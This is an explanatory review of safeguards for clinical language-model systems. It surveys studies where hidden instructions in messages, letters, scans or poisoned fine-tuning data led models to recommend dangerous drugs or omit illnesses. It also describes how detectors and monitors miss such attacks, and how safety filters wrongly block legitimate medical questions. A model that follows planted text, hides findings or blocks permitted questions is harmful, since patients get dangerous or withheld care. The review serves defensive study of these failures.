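# Combining guardrails and adversarial-attack defences in clinical AI

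## What are guardrails and adversarial-attack defences, and how do they differ?

Large language models (LLMs), the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now draft clinical notes, summarise patient records, support triage and answer patients' questions. Clinical systems built on them use two kinds of safeguard. Guardrails check content passing through the system for clinical mistakes and harm. Adversarial-attack defences try to stop people from steering the system with deliberately manipulated input. Guardrails developed mostly from work on patient safety and content moderation, and attack defences mostly from computer security. The two are based on different assumptions about why a system fails.

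### How a clinical language-model system runs

An LLM writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each token by how likely it is to follow the text so far. A clinical system adds ordinary software around the LLM. In our running example, a patient asks a hospital's medication assistant whether she can take ibuprofen with her new tablets. The software confirms who she is and fetches the relevant parts of her record, such as her medication list, allergies, recent blood results and letters from other clinics. It then searches a library of clinical guidelines for relevant passages. It sends all of this to the model, along with her question, as one long text that begins with the system prompt, which contains the hospital's standing instructions. The model writes an answer for the patient or, if the question needs a person, a draft message for a nurse, who reads it before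 anyone acts on it.

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) looks up documents and gives them to the model as context. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, explains in its catalogue of attacks on AI systems that RAG lets an operator change the information available to the system without retraining the model. However, a response can cite valid records and still overstate what they show, according to *Confident but unsupported*, an audit of LLMs that assess drug-induced liver injury.

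Some systems also take actions. In *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models*, Hossain, Hossain and Ansari (2025) use "agent" only for an LLM system that takes input from its surroundings, plans over several steps, calls outside tools and updates its memory with the results. The medication assistant is a limited example, since it can read records and write drafts but cannot change a prescription.

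### Guardrails and honest error

LLMs make mistakes even when no one is attacking them. The best-known kind is hallucination, which is output that sounds plausible but is false. *Safety Monitoring of High-Risk Antibiotics Using Artificial Intelligence*, a review of drug-safety tools, reports that models have fabricated drug interactions and invented references. Other errors attract less attention but are just as dangerous. *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk* cites an experiment in which six LLMs made 1.2 million calls to health-record tools and frequently failed to detect mismatched patient identities.

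A guardrail is a check outside the main model that blocks, changes or flags content, using a stated rule or a trained model's judgement. An output guardrail checks an answer or a proposed action before it reaches a patient, a clinician or another system. The term is used loosely, however. *Safeguarding large language models*, a survey, places guardrails between the user and the model. *The Need for Guardrails with Large Language Models in Medical Safety-Critical Settings* (Hakim, Painter and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges that the term has no precise definition, and also counts constraints on the model itself as guardrails.

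The work of Hakim's team, at Harvard and the drug company GSK among others, shows what a guardrail for honest error looks like. The team fine-tuned a model, small by today's standards, to turn Japanese reports of drug side effects into English narratives for safety reviewers. Experts who examined 210 of these narratives marked at least one drug-name error in 59% of them. Some of the errors were mere typing slips. An invented drug name is another matter, and the team treated it as a "never event", the patient-safety term for a serious incident that is wholly preventable. They therefore built a "hard" guardrail, one that gives a yes-or-no verdict: if a drug name appears in the Japanese source or the English text but not in both, the case leaves the normal workflow for correction. ("Soft" guardrails give a probability of error instead.)

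In a random sample of 20 cases, the check caught every drug name that the model had made up. It can miss misspelled names because it matches words against a dictionary. The sample was small and contained ordinary side-effect reports, none written to defeat the check, so the result gives a hospital only limited evidence about security.

### Attacks and the defences against them

Security researchers start by assuming that someone wants the system to fail. NIST's catalogue covers attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning, and it explicitly excludes design flaws that cause failures without an adversary, such as "inaccuracy". The invented drug names that most worry Hakim's team therefore fall outside it.

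Prompt injection is text that a model wrongly treats as an instruction. It is direct if it sits in the user's message and indirect if it sits in material the system reads. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's LLM to approve it. In clinical AI, such a line could sit in an imported note or an outside document. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (Goh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes this route for software that works inside health records.

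Prompt injection works because an LLM doesn't separate commands from data. It treats everything in the prompt as text from which to predict the next token. Databases once had a similar flaw, SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form ran as a command. Engineers fixed it by making the database handle commands and data separately. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable, and that builders should aim to make it less likely and limit the damage when it works.

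A jailbreak is a request worded to make a model produce content that its developer trained it to refuse. A user might present a request for unsafe medical advice as fiction or teaching material. The user carries out this attack knowingly. In indirect injection, the instructions are in material the model reads, so the user may be the victim. For example, a patient might ask an innocent question without knowing that a document in her record contains such instructions.

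An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberate change to an input, such as a scan, that causes a model to make a wrong prediction. A radiologist may see no difference between the altered image and the original. Data poisoning means planting false or malicious material in a model's training data or in the library a system retrieves from. NIST's glossary limits the term to training data, but the wider sense is more useful in a hospital, where a false dosing page in the guideline library can mislead a model that nobody has tampered with.

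Defences against these attacks differ in where they act. Input-side defences act on queries, retrieved documents, records or images before the main model answers. An injection detector, for example, scores incoming text for signs of a planted instruction. Other defences train the model itself to resist attacks, and still others restrict what the system can do once an attack has succeeded.

### Why neither does the other's job

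Suppose a patient takes methotrexate for arthritis. Arthritis patients take this drug once a week, and taking it every day can kill them. She asks the medication assistant when her next dose is due. The model misreads her record and tells her to take it every evening. An injection detector has already checked her question, her record and the guideline passage, and correctly passed all three because none contained a hostile instruction. The error came from the model itself, so only a check on the clinical content of the answer could have stopped it.

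Suppose a sentence planted in an outside letter leads the assistant to name the wrong drug. A general content filter such as Llama Guard, Meta's classifier for risks like violence and hate speech, may not block the answer, because it contains nothing abusive. *Enhancing Guardrails for Safe and Secure Healthcare AI* (Gangavarapu, 2024) argues more generally that such filters do not meet medicine's demand for truthfulness, and gives a made-up drug for high blood pressure as an example of the errors at stake.

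A stricter clinical guardrail can also fail here. The drug-name check that Hakim and colleagues built compares the model's text with its source. If the attacker wrote part of the source, the wrong drug may appear in both, in which case the check finds no mismatch. The check relies on the source being trustworthy. That was a fair assumption for catching translation errors, but indirect injection exploits it.

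Product comparisons don't help much in deciding which tools do both jobs. *Safeguarding large language models* compares six guardrail frameworks in a table and ticks none of them for robustness. A similar table by Gangavarapu covers three of the six and ticks two for robustness, NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails and Guardrails AI. A hospital would need test results to settle the disagreement, because the ticks are not measurements. Products also don't always fit just one category. For example, Gangavarapu's own design uses a version of Llama Guard to screen incoming messages for jailbreaks.

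The deeper difference is that honest mistakes turn up at some rate in ordinary use, whereas an attacker chooses cases deliberately. If 1 answer in 1,000 contains a dangerous mistake and a guardrail catches nine in ten of these, about 1 in 10,000 answers reaches a patient with a dangerous mistake. The hospital can check that figure by sampling its own traffic. For an attacker, if each attempt independently has a chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With *p* at 1% and 200 attempts, this is about 87%. Real attackers may do better, since an adaptive attacker changes the attack after seeing how the defences respond and can reuse whatever works.

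Studies of attacks report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that produce the outcome the study counts as success. One study may count any answer that the model should have refused, while another may count only answers that would injure a patient, so ASRs are comparable only if the definitions match. A filter that blocked every message would have an ASR of zero, so the ASR needs to be read alongside the false-positive rate, the share of legitimate clinical requests that a safeguard wrongly blocks. At a false-positive rate of 2%, a service that receives 1,000 legitimate questions a day would turn away 20 of them, some of which may be urgent.

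### Layered defence

No single check covers both error and attack, so designers use several, an approach called layered defence or defence in depth, in which one check can stop what another misses. The *Defense in Depth* history by the NRC, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, traces the phrase to the deep trench systems of the First World War. Engineers at the wartime plutonium reactors at Hanford, Washington, borrowed military language when they described their "lines of defense", which included shielding walls, backup cooling and a backup to the backup shutdown system. The full phrase seems to have entered nuclear safety in 1958, and by 1965 the head of the Atomic Energy Commission was applying it to civilian reactors. The NRC's glossary entry *Defense-in-depth* describes independent and redundant layers, so that safety never rests on one alone. However, Drouin, Wagner and colleagues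 (2016) note in *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth* that people have not always used the term consistently. Computer security took up the phrase for stacking controls such as passwords, firewalls and monitoring against attackers. Goh and colleagues apply the idea to hospital LLMs with four layers (access control, input validation, control of outputs and human review), and they acknowledge that their framework still needs validation in real hospitals.

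### What the medication assistant must protect

The assistant must give correct advice, keep the records it reads private, and be available when patients need it. These requirements correspond to three of the categories NIST uses to sort attackers' goals: integrity, privacy and availability. A flood of requests that need heavy computation can make the assistant unavailable, but so can a safeguard that blocks too much. For generative systems, NIST adds a fourth category, misuse, in which a user gets around restrictions to obtain harmful content, such as instructions for an overdose.

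How exposed each of these is depends on who can write to the assistant's inputs. The table sets out a plausible arrangement.

| Input | Who can write to it | Honest fault | Deliberate attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's message | The patient, or anyone with the patient's login | Wrong drug name, missing symptom | Direct prompt injection, jailbreak |
| Notes and medication list | Hospital staff and connected software | Outdated dose, note filed under the wrong patient | Indirect injection by an insider or through a stolen account |
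| Outside letters, scans and photos | Other clinics, pharmacies, the patient | Scanning error, old prescription | Indirect injection, adversarial perturbation |
| Guideline library | The hospital's editors and the publishers they copy from | Superseded guideline | Data poisoning |
| System prompt and settings | Hospital IT staff and the vendor | Badly worded rule | Tampering by an insider or a supplier |
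| The model | Its developer and anyone who fine-tunes it | Gaps in medical knowledge | Data poisoning, tampering with the model |

A secure login, the usual control on a hospital system, limits who can type a message or edit a note. It does little about an outside letter, because the patient logging in is genuine and any hostile text in the letter came from somebody else. The nurse reviews only the drafts. Nobody else reads an answer that goes straight to the patient, so software or the patient herself must catch any mistake or manipulation in it.

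## How can an attacker reach a clinical AI system?

To steer a clinical AI system, an attacker has to introduce a message, a document, an image, a set of training examples or a change to the software. A safeguard can stop the attack only if it inspects material that shows some sign of it. For example, checking the text entering the model can reveal a planted command, but it may miss tampering with the model itself, which can lead to dangerous advice even when the text is clean.

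Researchers have tested all of these routes, but mostly on models that developers have since replaced. The newest models in the clinical tests include OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, in studies from June and August 2026. Searches of PubMed and a large preprint archive in early October 2026 found no clinical injection test of GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 or Claude Opus 5.5.

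### The user's message

A logged-in user, whether the patient or someone with her password, can use direct prompt injection to threaten privacy as well as health. Goh and colleagues describe a poorly secured system with access to confidential records, in which a typed instruction could make the model list every patient with HIV. Ordinary software can prevent this by giving the model only the logged-in patient's record, so that it has no other patient's data to disclose.

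Jailbreaks are harder to rule out, and the system depends on the model's refusals and the checks around it. *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms* (April 2026) tested six consumer chatbots with requests for health disinformation. Claude and ChatGPT resisted every type of prompt, while Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Gemini had substantial weaknesses.

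Models refuse less reliably when a patient says she wants to treat herself and keeps asking. *TAF-MED* (2026) reports multi-turn tests from August in which physicians rated replies to 50 cases per model. Among conversations that began with a safe reply, Grok 4.3 later gave an unsafe one in 8 of 42, Claude Opus 4.6 in 19 of 40, GPT-5.4 in 26 of 41 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 36. An automated judge counted only 5 failures for Grok 4.3 and 16 for Opus 4.6, so software that screens answers may miss some unsafe replies that a physician would catch.

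An injection detector can in principle detect attacks on this route because they are in the message. But if it scores each message separately, it may miss a request that the user builds up over several turns. An output guardrail needs only the final answer, which it can compare with a record that nobody has altered.

### Software between the user and the model

A patient's question passes through her browser, the hospital's app and often a vendor's software before it reaches the model. An insider, a dishonest supplier or the maker of a malicious browser extension could change the question on the way. The patient would still see the question she typed, with no sign that the model had received a different one.

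Lee, Jun and colleagues simulated this kind of attack in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (*JAMA Network Open*, December 2025). They tested three lightweight models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) on 12 clinical scenarios. They ran each scenario three times per model with an injection and three times without as a control, for a total of 216 six-turn dialogues. In the injected runs, software added hidden text to the patient's message at the third turn, either tailored to her condition or citing invented research and guidelines. The attack counted as a success if the model recommended an unsafe or contraindicated treatment at the fourth turn.

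The injection succeeded in 102 of 108 dialogues (94.4%). GPT-4o-mini and Gemini failed every time, while Claude 3 Haiku resisted in 6 of its 36 dialogues, including all three in which the injection promoted thalidomide to a pregnant woman. In the control dialogues, the paper's overall count is 4 unsafe recommendations in 108, though its breakdown by scenario shows only one. Either figure is low enough to show that the injected text caused nearly all of the failures.

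The paper's summary also gives a success rate of 91.7% (33 of 36) for the scenarios with extremely high potential for harm. This conflicts with the paper's table, which lists five such scenarios, or 45 dialogues. The refusals the paper describes imply a rate of 93.3% (42 of 45), and the 33 of 36 figure belongs to the next-lower level of potential harm.

The patient asked about safety at the fifth turn, but the bad recommendation persisted at the sixth in 75 of 108 dialogues (69.4%). The rate ranged from 39% for Claude 3 Haiku to 86% for Gemini. A patient's follow-up question is therefore a weak safeguard. The injection's effect is less clear in the opioid scenarios, because 10 of 36 control dialogues also ended with a mildly inappropriate recommendation, compared with 18 of 36 with the injection.

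In October 2025, the team ran a small follow-up on three flagship models, using only the thalidomide scenario. Code simulating a compromised browser added hidden instructions to the first message. The attack succeeded in 5 of 5 trials on GPT-5, 5 of 5 on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4 of 5 on Claude Sonnet 4.5. No model made an unsafe recommendation in its five control trials.

Five trials are enough to show that the attack works on a stronger model and isn't a rare fluke, but they give only a rough estimate of how often it works. With 5 successes in 5, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 48% to 100%, and with 4 in 5, from 28% to over 99%. These intervals are too wide to rank the three models. The trials also repeat a single scenario, so they can't show how the models would respond to other drugs.

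The operator of a system can attack it more directly by changing the system prompt. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, *Nature Communications*, October 2025) tested this on 200 hospital discharge notes. GPT-4o recommended a dangerous drug combination for 1% of patients with a normal prompt and for 61% when malicious text was added. For Llama-3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, the rate rose from 3% to 86%. GPT-4o's recommendations of a COVID-19 vaccine fell from 88% to 6%, but this measure is less reliable because rates ranged from 8% to 100% across models that had not been attacked. Newer models did not do consistently better than older ones, and Llama-3.3 was more susceptible than the Llama-2 models.

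An injection detector on the hospital's server can check text that a browser extension has added, because the altered message still passes through the detector. Changes made later in the pipeline, such as edits to the system prompt, bypass the detector, but the hospital or its vendor controls that part of the system and can require a second person to approve each change.

An output guardrail can check the answer in both cases, provided the attacker hasn't tampered with the guardrail too. Lee and colleagues doubt that filtering recommendations afterwards should be the main defence, because injected advice can look like normal medical reasoning. This concern is reasonable for red ginseng, one of the substances in their scenarios, which has some weak evidence behind it, but less convincing for thalidomide in pregnancy, which a simple rule could block. Their experiments did not add a separate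 guardrail, so the 94.4% applies only to the models' built-in safeguards.

### Clinical notes and retrieved guidelines

Far more people can add to a patient's record, through letters and uploads from outside the hospital, than to the hospital's guideline library. An attacker who can add text to either source may insert a command, which an injection detector might recognise. But the attacker can also write false medical advice in the style of an ordinary note, without any command.

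Mahmud Omar and colleagues tested such advice in a study published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026. They took real discharge summaries and added one fabricated recommendation to each. One was to drink cold milk for bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus. For comparison, they used health myths from Reddit and 300 short scenarios written by physicians.

Accounts of the study's size differ. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, a press release from the researchers' own institution, and Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) both give more than a million prompts, but the press release counts nine models and Reuters counts 20. Dennstädt's *Medical False Statements* and the scholarly article *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* report 20 models and more than 3.4 million queries.

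Overall, the models accepted false information in about 32% of cases, according to Reuters. Dennstädt reports rates of 46.1% for the discharge notes and 8.9% for the Reddit posts. He also reports that GPT-4o accepted 10.6% of the false statements, while the much smaller Gemma-3-4b accepted over 60%. A medical model called MediPhi accepted none, but only because it refused to answer almost everything.

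The researchers conclude that how a claim is written affects these models more than whether it is correct. The gap between notes and Reddit posts is imperfect evidence of this because the claims were different. Common myths may be easier to recognise, since they were probably debunked many times in the training data.

*MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, June 2026) added one false sentence to each of 10,932 medical questions. It attributed the sentence to a patient, to an authority such as a guideline, or to nobody, which helps separate the effect of the claim from that of its source. Across 11 model configurations, 51.5% of previously correct answers became wrong, rising to 69.5% when the sentence was attributed to an authority. GPT-5.4 lost 36.1% of its correct answers and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 65.0%, both with extra reasoning switched on.

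In a second version of the test, the models saw a true sentence supporting the correct answer and false ones supporting each wrong answer. The average loss fell to 18.7%. This suggests that retrieving a sound guideline alongside a false letter would help. However, the test used multiple-choice questions, and a hospital cannot count on retrieving the right passage.

In September 2026, *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad) used 8,627 of the same questions to compare invented evidence for a wrong answer with a bare statement that the answer was correct. GPT-5.4 chose the wrong answer in 21% of cases after the invented evidence and in 49% after the bare statement. The statement's effect again depended heavily on its apparent source. It raised the choice of the wrong answer by 71 percentage points when it claimed to come from an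 authority, but by only 4 when it came from a patient. A forged specialist's letter is therefore likely to be more dangerous than the same claim in a patient's message.

Such a letter contains no command for an injection detector to find. *The Model Knows Better* (Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner, 2026) tested attacks on a system in which several LLMs discuss a case before deciding. The best existing defences stopped injected text that gave the models instructions, but a note that only attributed the wrong decision to expert consensus still succeeded in 31% of cases with Qwen and 44% with Llama, both open models.

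Sakib and colleagues separately asked the same models whether the patient's findings supported the injected text. The models rejected the text in 84% to 89% of the cases in which they had followed it. A layer that checks medical claims can therefore detect the attack even when nothing in the text looks hostile.

An output guardrail could do that checking, but it needs a source the attacker hasn't written to, such as a drug database. In tests by Linzmayer and Elhadad, a monitoring model that saw only the final response caught at most 32% of the corrupted decisions. It caught 78%, at a false-positive rate of 5%, when it could also read an open model's written reasoning and had guidance on what to look for. The companies behind the leading commercial models withhold their models' full reasoning.

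An attack that makes a model leave something out is even harder to notice. Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026), in *What the model knows but does not say*, planted instructions in 50 discharge letters that made the open model Gemma-3-27B omit illnesses from its summaries. A judge model that read only the summaries flagged 2 of the 50 under one form of the attack and 1 of the 50 under another. Two physicians who rated a sample of the model's answers flagged almost none of the omissions.

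A reader who also had the original letter could spot a missing cancer, but only by reading the whole letter, which is the work the summary was meant to save. Hauke and colleagues got more promising results by using a second model to turn the first model's internal activity into text. From that text, the judge flagged 49 and 45 of the 50 cases. The method caught only 7 of 50 cases in one form of a different attack, which made the model quietly favour a particular drug. It also requires access to the model's internal workings, which a hospital renting a commercial model normally lacks.

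### Images

Hospitals receive many scans from outside, on discs or through shared servers, and patients send photographs of rashes and moles. Vision-language models, which take both images and text, also read any words that appear in an image. An attacker can therefore write an instruction into a scan, in faint or tiny letters that a doctor is unlikely to notice.

Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, tested prompt injection on images of confirmed cancers from 18 patients. There were three images of each of six kinds: CT, MRI, ultrasound, endoscopy, microscope slides and photographs of melanoma. They asked four models from 2024 to describe the images, with and without hidden instructions to report that the organ looked healthy. They put the instructions in the text prompt, the image itself or the image before it, for a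 total of 594 attacks. Each model also saw every unaltered image three times as a control.

| Model | Cancers missed without injection | Cancers missed with injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

Even without an attack, all of these models missed too many cancers to be fit to read scans unaided. Clusmann and colleagues therefore define the attack success rate as the increase in missed cancers over the control, which is 67% for GPT-4o. Lee and colleagues counted every unsafe recommendation without subtracting a control rate, so their 94.4% isn't directly comparable.

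Faint text worked about as well as bold text on GPT-4o and Reka Core but much less well on the two Claude models. Telling the models to behave ethically did not protect three of the four, nor did having a second copy of the model look for malicious content, nor did combining the two. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the ethical instruction cut the attack success rate from 64.8% to 27.8%.

*Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, a later study of surgical images, tested a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Injected text cut its average accuracy over eight tasks from 0.80 to 0.45. Accuracy fell further for Gemini 1.5 Pro, o4-mini and Qwen 2.5-VL, to 0.26 or below. Instructions did more damage when they stayed in the images longer.

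A detector that processes only text will miss an instruction written into a scan, so the system needs one that extracts words from images. That detector would still miss an adversarial perturbation, which contains no words and needs a different kind of image check. An output guardrail that checks only the report can't help much with either attack, because a false report of a healthy liver reads just like a true one. A nurse who reads only the draft message couldn't catch the missed tumour either, but a radiologist who looks at the scan could.

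### Fine-tuning and training data

Many clinical products start from a general model that a vendor or research group has fine-tuned on medical examples. Whoever supplies those examples, or the finished model, can change how the model behaves. Yang and colleagues tested this by training models on 1,000 discharge notes, paired with harmful answers for one set of models and normal answers for another. GPT-4o recommended a dangerous drug combination for 60% of test patients after the harmful training and for 0.5% after the normal training. The figures for Llama-3.3 70B were 95% and 5%.

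Standard medical exams would probably not have revealed the tampering. On MedQA, a set of questions from US medical licensing exams, the GPT-4o model poisoned to give dangerous drug advice scored 80.2%, against 80.8% for the clean version. The gap was wider on PubMedQA, which tests understanding of research papers, at 61.2% against 67.7%. But a hospital with only the poisoned model would have no clean score to compare it with.

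Poisoning a model's fine-tuning data needs considerable access. Harmful recommendations became more common as the poisoned share of the training examples grew, and for some tasks the effect levelled off only at around 75%. A few bad records in a large collection would have had much less effect. The more realistic danger is a supplier who controls the whole fine-tuning process, or a tampered model that a hospital downloads. Attackers can also plant false medical claims on websites that developers later collect as training data, which requires no access to the hospital or its suppliers.

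Input-side detectors have little to flag here, because the patient's question and record are genuine. Yang and colleagues tried rewording the prompts before they reached the model, which reduced the average success rate of the fine-tuning attack on GPT-4o by 43 percentage points. The reduction was only about 10 points when the attacker had also used reworded prompts in training. They also found that poisoned models had somewhat larger internal weights than clean ones, but a hospital would need a clean version for comparison. They advise using fine-tuned models only from trusted sources. Beyond that, the hospital depends on an output guardrail that checks the model's advice against independent medical knowledge.

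### Which layers cover which routes

The table describes the case where the answer goes to the patient without a clinician reading it first. "Yes" means that a layer could in principle detect or prevent the attack, not that it does so reliably. The last column names the layer if only one covers the route.

| Route | Injection detector or image check | Output guardrail | Access and supplier controls | Only layer |
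|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak or injection in the user's message | Yes | Yes | Only for other patients' data | |
| Message altered in the browser | Yes | Yes | No | |
| System prompt altered by an insider or supplier | No | Yes | Yes | |
| Outside letter with a command to give wrong advice | Yes | Yes, with an independent medical source | No | |
| Outside letter with a command to omit a finding | Yes | No, unless it also reads the letter | No | **Detector** |
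| Outside letter with false advice and no command | No | Yes, with an independent medical source | No | **Output guardrail** |
| False page in the guideline library | No | Yes, with an independent medical source | Yes | |
| Hidden instruction or perturbation in an image | Yes | No | No | **Image check** |
| Poisoned fine-tuning data or tampered model | No | Yes | Yes | |
| False claims in a developer's web training data | No | Yes | No | **Output guardrail** |

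## How do input-side defences work?

In the medication assistant, input-side defences can read the patient's question, her record and the retrieved guideline passages, but not the model's advice, which hasn't been generated yet. They differ in what they examine, what they do with it and the resources they need.

| Defence | What it examines | What it does | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query classifier | The user's message | Accepts or rejects the message | Blocks some legitimate questions |
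| Instruction detector | Records and retrieved documents | Blocks a document that seems to contain a command | Loses the document's useful content |
| Labelling | Nothing | Marks outside text as information | Depends on the model to respect the label |
| Source-ranking training | Nothing once training ends | Teaches the model whose instructions come first | Needs access to the model's training |
| Sanitiser | Records and retrieved documents | Deletes or rewrites suspicious passages | Can remove medical facts |
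| Activation detector | The model's internal activity | Flags a prompt or a conversation | Needs access to the model's internals |
| Reminder | Nothing | Adds a caution to the prompt | May send more cases to staff |
| Image defences | Scans and photographs | Harden the model, clean the image or flag it | Can lower accuracy on ordinary images |

### Classifiers that accept or reject a query

A query classifier is a separate model, usually much smaller than the one it protects. The hospital's software sends it the patient's message and gets back a verdict or a score. Google's ShieldGemma, for example, gives a probability that a message is unsafe, and the operator chooses the cut-off above which the software blocks it. A lower cut-off stops more harmful requests and also more legitimate ones. If the software blocks a message, the patient gets a standard refusal and the message doesn't reach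 the main model.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, tested four of these filters on medical questions. Their benchmark, MEDHARM, contains 1,100 harmful queries, with 110 in each of ten categories such as deliberate overdose, covert poisoning and harm to a fetus. LLMs drafted the queries, and reviewers with medical backgrounds discarded or rewrote them. About 40% of the queries use a professional pretext, such as a toxicology report. For legitimate queries, the team used 1,000 licensing-exam questions from MedQA.

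| Filter | Harmful queries blocked (of 1,100) | Rate from the count | Rate the paper prints | Legitimate queries blocked (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 1,085 | 98.6% | 98.6% | 74 |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 | 1,063 | 96.6% | 97.5% | 38 |
| ShieldGemma | 1,044 | 94.9% | 98.5% | 53 |
| OpenAI's moderation model | 506 | 46.0% | 46.0% | 2 |

The counts and percentages for Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma don't match. The paper's appendix also gives lower false-positive rates than its main table: 6.4% instead of 7.4% for Llama Guard, 1.3% instead of 5.3% for ShieldGemma, and 0.1% instead of 0.2% for OpenAI's model. Despite these discrepancies, three filters stop nearly all the harmful queries but block a noticeable share of legitimate ones, while OpenAI's model blocks almost no legitimate queries but misses more than half of the harmful ones.

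The better choice for a hospital depends on how rare harmful messages are. If 10 in every 10,000 messages are harmful, then at the rates in the table, Llama Guard would stop nearly all ten, along with about 740 legitimate questions. That is roughly 75 false alarms for each harmful message stopped. OpenAI's model would stop four or five of the ten and about 20 legitimate questions.

The false-positive rate on patients' own messages could well be higher, because exam questions are easier to recognise as harmless. They are long, professional in tone and plainly educational. A worried patient's question about how many of her tablets would be dangerous is much more similar to the prompts in the harmful set. Even professional wording didn't always prevent false positives. Llama Guard rejected a question about which drugs relieve breathing distress at the end of life, and another about preventing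 respiratory depression in intensive care.

How much a filter helps depends on the model behind it. Without a filter, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small general model from Meta, gave unsafe content for 1.6% of the harmful queries. Llama Guard reduced this to 0.1%. The same filter reduced the rate for OpenBioLLM-8B, a medical model, from 61.8% to 0.1%. OpenAI's filter blocked 506 queries but left Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's rate at 1.6%, so the model would have handled nearly all of those queries safely anyway. Some commercial models have little unsafe output for a filter to prevent. Without a filter, GPT-5.3 gave unsafe content for only 0.2% of the queries, although GPT-5.5 did so for 4.1%.

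An LLM judge scored the answers. It agreed with human raters on whether an answer was unsafe for 91% of a 200-query sample, so small differences between models may be noise.

Li and colleagues scored answers for safe helpfulness, which means withholding dangerous detail while still offering sound guidance, such as a general safety principle or advice to see a doctor. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 96.2 out of 100 on its own, but only 1.3 when Llama Guard screened its queries. The filter blocked 1,085 of the 1,100 queries before the model saw them, and the standard refusal that replaced each answer scored zero. Only 1.4% of queries reached the model, so the score could not rise above 1.4.

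This arithmetic also makes the printed 98.5% for ShieldGemma more plausible than the count of 1,044 blocked queries. The same Llama model also scored 1.3 when ShieldGemma screened its queries. If ShieldGemma had blocked only 1,044, 56 would have reached the model and the score would probably have been nearer 5.

A hospital can recover much of this loss without changing the filter, by writing a better message for blocked users. MEDHARM's categories include suicide and overdose, and a patient who asks about either needs a crisis line or a nurse rather than a bare refusal. Another of the paper's scores, "refusal adequacy", hides this problem. Its rules give half marks to a refusal without an explanation, yet the filtered systems scored above 99.

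### Detectors of embedded instructions

Query classifiers like Llama Guard screen for harmful subject matter, so they can miss a planted command (an injection) that contains none. *PARSE* (Pai, 2026) cites an earlier test in which Llama Guard 3 flagged 11% of plainly worded injections and none of those written in professional vocabulary, though the test used stand-ins for the second group because the original texts were lost. An injection detector is trained on examples of planted commands and withholds any letter, note or retrieved passage that scores above its cut-off.

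In *CommandSans*, Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2025) compared their method with Sentinel, a recent detector of this kind. One of their tests was AgentDojo, a set of 97 office tasks such as managing email and booking travel. When there was no attack, GPT-4o completed 69% of the tasks without the detector but only 7% with it, because the detector kept mistaking ordinary material for an attack and halting the agent. The detector also reduced the attack success rate to zero, but largely because it had almost stopped the agent from working.

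Results on other benchmarks in the same paper show how much a detector depends on the wording of the attack. On InjecAgent, where the attacks open with stock phrases, Sentinel reduced the attack success rate on GPT-4 from 46.4% to 0.9%. On BIPIA, where the planted instructions blend into realistic text, it cut the rate for questions about emails from 68.5% to 6.5% but did not reduce it for summaries (61.5% without the detector and 63.0% with it). A single detection figure from a vendor is therefore a poor guide to how the product would perform on clinic letters.

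Blocking a whole document is also risky in medicine. If the detector withholds an outside letter because of one odd sentence, the assistant loses the allergy recorded in the next paragraph. The software should at least flag the missing letter to the model and the nurse, since a record with a hidden gap can be as misleading as a false one.

### Labelling outside text and ranking its authority

A less drastic approach keeps the letter and tells the model its source. Spotlighting puts markers around retrieved text so that the model can distinguish it from trusted instructions. Sandwiching repeats the original instructions after the retrieved text, so that the genuine task comes last. Both methods add only a little text to the prompt. However, labelling the text only makes the model less likely to follow a planted command, and it may still do so.

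Das and colleagues cite research in which spotlighting cut attack success from over 50% to under 2%. Pai found a much smaller effect on real professional documents. Pai's benchmark has 122 tasks, each built on a real text, such as a company filing, a federal rule or a clinical trial abstract, cut to at most 500 words. An LLM wrote the tasks and the planted text, using each field's vocabulary, and nobody checked them by hand. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the planted text in 31 tasks without a defence, in 23 with spotlighting and in 23 with sandwiching. Neither reduction is statistically significant after correction for the number of defences tested.

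Only 23 of the tasks were medical. The attack succeeded in 5 of these without a defence, in 4 with spotlighting and in 2 with sandwiching. These numbers are far too small to establish which defence works better on clinical text.

Developers can also train a model to prioritise instructions by their source. They give it examples in which instructions conflict, and reward it for following the system prompt over the user and the user over retrieved text. Das and colleagues cite a finding that such training improved protection of the system prompt by 63%. They also describe ASIDE, which encodes instructions and data differently inside the model, so that it no longer relies on markers in the text to tell them apart. A hospital that rents a commercial model can't add this training itself, so it depends on what the developer has done.

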